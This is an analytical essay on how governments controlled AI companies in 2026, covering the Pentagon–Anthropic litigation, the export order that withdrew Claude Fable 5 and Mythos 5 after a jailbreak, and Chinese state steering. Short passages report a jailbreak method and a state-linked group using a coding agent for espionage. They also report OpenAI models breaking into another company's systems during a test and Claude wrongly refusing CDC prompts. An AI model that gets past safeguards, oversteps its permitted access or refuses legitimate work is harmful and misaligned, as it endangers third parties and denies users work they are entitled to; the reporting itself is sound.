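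The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin suspended everything that Anthropic had challenged in San Francisco, but on 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic might lose money, but gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), gives Anthropic's refusal as the reason for the designation. MeriTalk reported that after April contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts, although civilian agencies could still buy it.

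| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, one judge | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Whose actions count as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspends the designation and both orders | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
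| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| Appeals | The government appealed the March ruling, then both sides agreed to wait for the Washington court | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin decided in August that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Much of the evidence for the last point came from officials. Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the label, said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance".

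The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the private talks had been polite and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers were covering the dispute. She thought it plausible that officials would have quietly signed a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public.

She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. It had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first disclosing its reasons or hearing a reply, and it could not point to an emergency that justified the haste. A reply could have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, where he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it had no such access, and the government offered nothing to contradict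 it.

The government's lawyers then changed their argument, saying the danger was that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update in future. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only the department's lack of trust set Anthropic apart.

Lin held that the designation also broke the 2010 law, because Congress had aimed it at covert sabotage, not at open disagreement over a contract. The law required Hegseth to discuss milder measures, and he had not. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government admitted that no law let Hegseth ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

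Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

A month later, two of the three judges in Washington, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation. They found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

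*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, examines the majority's reading of the law. Anthropic argued that words such as "sabotage" showed that Congress meant hostile actors. The majority gave the other words in the law's list their plain meaning, so that "manipulate" can mean to control a product skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow a function. The judges concluded that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, an open, loyal supplier can be a supply-chain risk if it limits what the military does with its product.

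Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's definition would make any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considered unreasonable a certain danger. At the May hearing she had called the label "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

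The two rulings conflict less than they seem on the meaning of the laws, since a supplier might meet the broad test in the 2018 law but not the narrow one in the 2010 law. They are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's finding that Hegseth had not broken any limits in the 2018 law "or the Constitution". Lin had found that the same officials violated free speech and due process rights in a decision they made on the same day.

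Anthropic says in its request for a rehearing that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when there is no sign of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's argument is most convincing about future models. Katsas remarked at the hearing that it hardly mattered which version of Claude the judges considered, because AI "three months from now will be totally different". Testers can miss behaviour they don't think to look for. A company could also limit a model's uses through training, without a contract term. Something like this happened by accident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and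 Prevention, the federal public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a commander in battle could not wait for that.

The Pentagon could also argue that declining to buy Claude would not have removed it from contractors' products. Thayer, who wrote a legal brief for the government's side, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The democratic argument against company control also applies. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

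Anthropic accepts much of this. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) begins by saying the case is not about forcing the department to do business with the company. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the department could simply stop buying a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules appear to cover risky subcontractors too. If so, the democratic argument justifies ending a contract but not using a label Congress created for saboteurs. A company planning to sabotage the military would also be unlikely to announce its objections first and offer to help find a replacement.

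Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare holds up better against the democratic argument than its restriction on surveillance. The objection to autonomous warfare was largely technical, and a buyer normally wants a manufacturer to say when a product is unreliable for a particular job. The objection to surveillance was more political, because it concerned what the law ought to forbid, and elected legislators have a better claim to decide that than a company does. Overall, the Pentagon had a good case for dropping Anthropic but a poor one for treating it as an adversary.

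### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. By its account, the contract allows all lawful uses and refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism from users and employees, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In early March the company added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater".

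If OpenAI described the deal accurately, it accepted looser wording than Anthropic but kept more technical control. Once Anthropic's model was on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not see or stop anything, while a supplier that runs its own filters in the cloud could block a request. Michael's memo warned about this kind of interference, and the Pentagon's willingness to accept it from OpenAI supports Lin's conclusion that technical risk was not the main reason for punishing Anthropic.

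Other suppliers also accepted the Pentagon's formula. xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems in February. The Information reported in April that Google had signed a classified deal for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly says Google's models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful military decisions. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks.

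These contracts mention the same two dangers that worried Anthropic, but they differ from what Anthropic wanted in who decides whether a use is allowed. Anthropic wanted its own prohibitions to apply even where the law allowed the use, while Google's reported terms leave the government to decide what is lawful.

Many employees of these companies sided with Anthropic. OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and large technology trade associations filed another. But none of the companies that could have replaced Anthropic refused to do so. The Pentagon therefore never faced a united front of suppliers, which would have given them more leverage under Emerson's account of power.

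### Business with the government after the ban

Officials still wanted Anthropic's models. The company briefed several government agencies on Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had started to deploy it. Lin thought that officials who really believed Anthropic might poison its software would not have done this.

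The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic responded by filing a second petition in Washington (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). That month the government also issued an order on foreign users, so it was treating Anthropic's technology as too valuable to share abroad while the Pentagon treated the company as too dangerous to buy from.

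The commercial damage is hard to measure. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic expressing fear or confusion, and defence contractors began to review their use of Claude. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if the full ban stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in total revenue in 2026.

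That estimate was a forecast, and Lin's injunction suspended most of the ban after a month. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown during the spring, but Lin gave them little weight because the injunction was protecting the company at the time. She also noted that Anthropic's rivals and other contractors had reason to fear similar treatment, so the ban may have silenced companies that lost no money from it.

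### What the refusal says about control

On forbidden uses, the dispute counts against the view that companies become instruments of the state. Anthropic refused a direct demand from the defence secretary and kept refusing when the president joined in. Nothing in the court records suggests that the Pentagon ever obtained Claude without the two restrictions. But Anthropic controlled only the uses of its own model. Other companies supplied the military on the terms it had rejected, so its refusal could not ensure that AI stayed out of autonomous weapons or surveillance.

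The government had more success in deciding whom Anthropic could serve. It took away the company's defence business, including work through contractors, and the appeals court has so far allowed this. It failed to extend the ban to contractors' other business, and the March injunction stopped the ban on civilian agencies using Anthropic's products. The instrument view therefore holds for work the Pentagon pays for, but much less for the rest of the economy. The episode provides little evidence about control over training, because Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act.

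Anthropic's survival gives the autonomy view some support. The company kept its products, its managers and most of its customers, and officials soon wanted its next model. But it could not keep the Pentagon as a customer on its own terms, and it spent most of 2026 in court over a limit that the department had accepted for two years.

The replaceability view explains the outcome better than it explains the timing, because officials imposed the penalty before any rival's model was ready to take over Claude's classified work. Hegseth seems to have believed that he already had substitutes, and the six-month phase-out let the Pentagon keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. The bargaining model depends on how easily officials think they can switch, even if they are wrong.

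The model also suggests why Anthropic defied a threat that officials were clearly willing to carry out. Either it expected the courts to overturn the penalty, or it had a great deal to lose by yielding. Anthropic said in court that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Outsiders can't verify how much that influenced its managers, but a company that markets itself on safety has more to lose by yielding than one that doesn't.

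Another supplier that refused the Pentagon now would be in a weaker position than Anthropic was. Several companies have agreements for classified work, so the department could replace it faster. Unless the full appeals court reverses the September ruling, the department could also designate the next company a supply-chain risk without having to show hostile motive.

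## Can a government stop a model or a line of research?

In the Pentagon dispute, officials wanted to use Claude in more ways than Anthropic would allow. From June 2026, other officials wanted to restrict AI. They invited companies to submit new models for testing, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and reportedly asked for a pause in research on breaking encryption.

### Thirty days of voluntary access

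*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

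The order doesn't require any company to take part in testing, and officials can't use it to block a model that alarms them in testing. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that made it easier to design a biological virus could fall outside them. The order's text supports the Cairo Review essay, which called early access voluntary, over Fried, who described it as a requirement.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May. He put it off because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). If those calls changed his mind, they are better evidence of industry influence than the companies' 2025 filings.

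The order's clause against mandatory licensing only stops officials from treating that section as authority for a licensing scheme. Another clause preserves every power that Congress has given to an agency, and a third prevents anyone from suing the government to enforce the order. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export law ten days later without breaching the order.

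### How Fable 5 disappeared

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, before the voluntary framework existed. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to selected organisations, but it was open to the public and has safeguards against helping hackers. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

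Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Herrera and Nolan's source in *The week that changed AI* (2026) said officials had given no earlier sign that they saw a national security threat. The accounts conflict on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act first, and both come from unnamed sources.

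At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff, could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Many requests reach a model through other companies' software, so the developer may not know who sent them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that the rule could cover a foreign employee whose work tools passed prompts to Fable automatically. Blocking everyone was the only sure way to comply that night, and officials had reportedly demanded it that afternoon.

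According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the concern was the jailbreak, which it described as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic complied with the directive, but argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that if a narrow flaw were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, almost all new releases would stop.

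Sacks gave the government's side in public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

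The jailbreak was probably not the only reason officials acted. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China.

### Amazon and the other cloud companies

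Amazon's reported part in the affair attracted a lot of attention because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies chips that Anthropic uses to train and run its models. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also said that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

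Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* reports that one unnamed person confirmed the outline to Reuters. Axios' sources said at least five other companies had also called officials. Amazon has not denied any of this, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risk, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Both accounts may be true, since a call can prompt an evaluation.

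Amazon's motives are unclear. As an investor, it stood to lose if Anthropic's best product disappeared. But it also sells to the government and had made an agreement with the Pentagon the month before, so it had reason to be seen reporting a danger. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* calls it unusual for a major investor to turn in its own portfolio company.

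A cloud company has no legal authority over when a developer releases a model. Its influence comes from testing the model early, reselling it, and having access to officials. That influence has since become more formal. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. Google competes with Anthropic in building models, so it may help define the flaws that could get a rival's product withdrawn.

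### How the order ended

Talks between Anthropic and the White House had reached an impasse by 16 June. Ten days later Lutnick wrote again, exempting certain organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence rule for Mythos. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed offline. The first customers to get a model back were those whose defences the government cared about most, which broadly fits the replaceability view.

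Lutnick lifted all the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to a letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Spencer Fane's more detailed list of Anthropic's promises includes pre-release access for government testers and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also trained a filter that blocks the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

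According to press reports, officials had wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. They accepted much weaker safeguards but obtained a lasting role in Anthropic's releases. The order of 2 June made early access optional for every company, but four weeks later Anthropic agreed to it as part of the terms for getting its products back.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence rule if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal. The precise commitments are also secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had broken them.

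### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied partly on the deemed-export rule, which bars showing controlled technology to foreigners in the United States without a licence. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, and Just Security says it has done so fairly regularly for chips bound for China. No administration had used such a letter on a particular AI model before.

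Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation aimed at military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither easily supports a rule broad enough to cover ordinary Canadians as well as Russian intelligence agents.

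The harder legal question is whether using a model transfers any technology. Someone who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

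Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers distillation, the government's best reply. A rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might be a slow transfer of the technology. But the regulations exempt finished programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can often work back from a program to its source code. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an answer containing attack code could itself be controlled technology. That theory better fits the stated worry about hacking, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

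Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, unlike the supply-chain designation. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI disagreed, telling Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June because it had employees in Canada who used Fable, but Lutnick lifted the restrictions a week later, before any court had settled the question. Judges seldom rule on an order that no longer applies, so the department may be able to use the same theory again without having defended it.

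R Street argues in an essay on the affair that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, as they do for machines with serial numbers. But a model that runs on a company's servers also has a chokepoint, because every request passes through those servers, which is why one letter could remove Fable worldwide in an evening.

### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a "small group of trusted partners". The company had shared the partners' names with officials and called the arrangement a short-term step. Altman wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

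OpenAI had just seen its closest rival lose two models for refusing a similar request, or at least for failing to satisfy officials in time. In July, when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Carrying out the threat once had considerably damaged American AI's reputation abroad, but in Ellsberg's terms it had also made the threat believable, so officials may seldom need to do it again.

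### A pause in cryptography

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets with mathematical problems that take too long to solve. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that researchers had found with an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened systems in use, and Anthropic published both.

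The companies kept later, more serious findings private. The New York Times reported on 3 December that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, and neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report by the next day (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

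In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the government's new standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and had consulted officials closely about "what to disclose and when".

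The statement did not mention a request to pause, and the companies did not announce a pause. They argued that searching for weaknesses gives defenders time to act, and endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That reads like a polite public answer to a private request. The companies accepted limits on publication, but outsiders can't tell whether they stopped any research. Anthropic was still publishing some cryptography research on 30 November, when it announced a theoretical attack on quantum-resistant encryption.

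VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on 6 December that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken the main forms of encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them did. Officials feared that China might steal the work.

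VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and likened this to "a secret regulatory regime", but he named no models or sources for this claim. If he is right, the government already does much of what the June order said it would not authorise. But no law requires approval, so it is hard to know what a rejection means. A company might have dropped a model for its own reasons after a discouraging conversation.

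The NSA has a conflict of interest here because it both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so it could gain from keeping a weakness secret. But on 2 December it publicly urged organisations to change their encryption immediately, sooner than even the companies had expected, which suggests it was not trying to keep this weakness secret.

### Comparing the three tools

| | Voluntary early access | Formal order | Private request |
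|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The executive order of 2 June | The licence rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The limited release of GPT-5.6; the reported pause in cryptography |
| Speed | 60 days to design, then up to 30 days for each model | Under five hours from letter to shutdown | Potentially immediate |
| Legal basis | The president's order, plus the company's consent | Export control law, in a new and disputed use | None needed, though officials can hint at other powers |
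| Openness to challenge | Little to challenge, because a company can decline | Companies and customers can sue, but an order may end before a court rules | Almost none, since there may be nothing on paper |
| Company's response | Anthropic promised access as part of a settlement | Anthropic objected in public and complied the same evening | OpenAI complied over GPT-5.6; unclear for cryptography |
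| Evidence | Published text | Letters and public statements; unnamed sources for what led to the order | OpenAI's own announcement; unnamed sources for cryptography |

A company can refuse a private request, and the public can't find out about it. Such requests may be the most powerful of these tools in practice, because officials who have shown that they will issue a formal order don't have to mention it. They can also cite earlier promises. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 5 December Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded the companies of what they had "committed in the historic White House Accord". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes that voluntary agreement, made on 29 September, as telling the companies to "police yourselves".

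Governments seem to have more control over a model's release than over its use. Anthropic held out against the Pentagon for months but gave way to Lutnick in hours. Unlike the Pentagon, Lutnick didn't need Anthropic to sign anything, and continuing to serve foreign customers would have been a crime. This supports the instrument view on release and access. Research is harder to stop because officials have to know what a company is studying, and so far they seem to have learned about the cryptography work from the companies themselves.

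### The case for a power to stop

Officials had good reason to worry about hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that within 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. Each attempt cost about £65. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to do 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations.

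A government that waits for proof of harm may wait too long, as the FAA did after the first 737 MAX crash. A method for breaking encryption can't be withdrawn once it is published, and a company that has just launched a flagship product is a poor judge of whether to withdraw it. Powers over release may not be enough either. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and no rule about public release would have prevented that.

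This case only weakly supports the Fable order, though. Officials left GPT-5.5 on sale although it could reproduce the results that had alarmed them. One official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. That may be true of their general ability, but it doesn't explain why this jailbreak mattered. The best defense of the order is that a narrow jailbreak might have been the first sign of a wider one. But the order took away a tool that defenders were using and locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom may have been needed to fix the flaw.

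The order also didn't affect models from elsewhere. That same summer, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and planned to let anyone download its weights. British and American government testers found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. An order against one American company can give defenders some time, probably months, but this helps only if they use that time to prepare.

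The complaint about improvisation is harder to answer. Kessler confirmed that no other department had to review the letter to Anthropic. Hegseth, who was still fighting the company in court, celebrated it. With no published standard, nobody could tell whether the letter was a justified emergency measure or a continuation of that dispute. Keeping it secret also achieved little, since Bloomberg published it within four days. Secrecy is easier to defend for cryptography, where even describing a weakness could help an attacker. That is a reason to hide the findings, but it doesn't explain why the existence of a review process should be secret.

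Congress could let officials act quickly by allowing them to suspend a model for a few weeks based on a technical finding. Officials would then have to show their evidence to a judge, in private if necessary, or let the order lapse. Anthropic asked for something similar in June, when Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model after independent assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process for future model releases". Rozenshtein thinks only Congress can provide proper standards, and members of both parties complained to Kessler about relying on private letters or enforcement instead of general rules.

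Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". The companies mainly want rules that limit what officials can do to them. Officials have less reason to write such rules quickly, because the threat of another letter already gets them early access, and companies would know from a published standard exactly when they could safely refuse.

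## Do AI companies outside the United States answer to their states?

Unlike the US federal government, China's government has general rules for releasing AI models. Since August 2023, companies have had to register a model before offering it to the Chinese public. China therefore seems the most likely place to find AI companies that serve as instruments of the state, even though private investors own most of its leading ones. South Korea and France also back private champions, but their governments have far fewer ways to direct them.

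### How Beijing steers companies it doesn't own

To register a model, a company assesses its risks and files the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company must test the model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, the first of which is incitement to overthrow the state. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should. The standard covers speech much more than hacking. The rules exclude models that a company uses only internally, so registration gives officials a say over release but not over training.

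The Cairo Review essay calls China's approach "state steering" and argues that Beijing seldom needs to seize a company because it has many other ways to influence one. Security reviews are among the harshest. Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed in New York in 2021 although regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Regulators pulled its app from Chinese stores within days and later fined it about $1.2 billion. Platforms with data on more than a million users now have to pass a review before listing abroad.

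Spending and subsidies give the Chinese state a gentler way to influence AI companies. State-owned companies buy AI services, and the 2026–2030 five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing power, leasing schemes and national coordination of supply. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres, including those of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, if they ran on Chinese chips. A company can refuse the discount, but competitors that accept it will have cheaper power.

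The Chinese state also buys small stakes in private companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. By comparison, the US government got no board seat when it bought 9.9% of Intel. According to Global Finance's *Parsing State Ownership In China*, nearly a quarter of China's private listed companies have minority shareholders that answer at least indirectly to the State Council, China's cabinet. Many of these stakes are probably ordinary investments, since one state-backed fund bought shares widely to prop up the stock market in 2015.

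The Chinese Communist Party expects any company that employs at least three party members to set up a party organisation. In private firms these organisations have no formal vote on business decisions, and outsiders rarely learn how much managers listen to them.

### Ownership as a guide to control

In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), written well before the AI boom, the legal scholars Milhaupt and Zheng argued that ownership reveals little about who controls a Chinese firm. They think the state has less control over the companies it owns, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. Large, successful firms, whether state-owned or private, dominate their markets, receive subsidies, stay close to officials and carry out state policy.

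Milhaupt and Zheng explain this by "capture of the state", in which a firm prospers by getting close to the officials who hand out money, licences and protection. They found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private firms had belonged to party or state bodies, such as legislatures and advisory councils. This closeness seems to bring obedience as well as influence, because a firm that depends on official favour can't risk losing it. The autonomy view, by contrast, treats influence over officials as a source of independence.

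Their claim that Beijing can control firms it doesn't own looks stronger now than it did in 2015, but their claim that companies had captured the state looks weaker. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, and in 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion. Companies that had captured the state should have been harder to punish. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was among the executives who met President Xi in February 2025, weeks after one of the company's models became famous abroad. In that case closeness to the state followed success, and DeepSeek had built its model with money from Liang's hedge fund.

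### Why Beijing holds back

According to the Cairo Review essay, a nationalised company might fall behind even with privileged access to computing power, because Chinese developers need committed young engineers, open research and commercial customers. The essay cites policy documents that promise better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. Officials may not keep these promises, but the promises suggest that they know what state intervention could damage.

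DeepSeek's experience with chips is better evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's processors instead of Nvidia's. Training kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips only to run the finished model. The launch slipped by months. Officials evidently tolerated the switch back to Nvidia, perhaps because they cared at least as much about the model as about the chips.

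Competition gives Beijing another reason for restraint. Several Chinese companies are racing to release models, and a state takeover of one would warn founders and investors in the others. It would also hurt sales abroad. The essay suggests that some foreign users choose downloadable Chinese models because they don't trust Washington to keep American ones available, and those users would have less reason to do so if Beijing visibly ran the developers.

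### Direct intervention in 2025 and 2026

Beijing has shown restraint, but it still gives companies orders. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Companies that wanted the chip for commercial reasons apparently gave it up so that domestic chipmakers would have more customers.

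Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now also need official approval to go abroad. The report relies on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). It is plausible, though, because Beijing had reportedly advised AI executives in March 2025 not to visit the United States. American companies have some protection from government pressure because their researchers can easily leave. Travel limits weaken that protection in China, but unhappy engineers there can still join a domestic rival or do less work.

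The best-documented case is Manus, a developer of AI agents that Chinese founders started and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion that December. According to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026), Chinese officials began reviewing the deal almost immediately, and in March 2026 they barred two of the co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April, China's state planning agency banned the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to "withdraw the acquisition transaction" (Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

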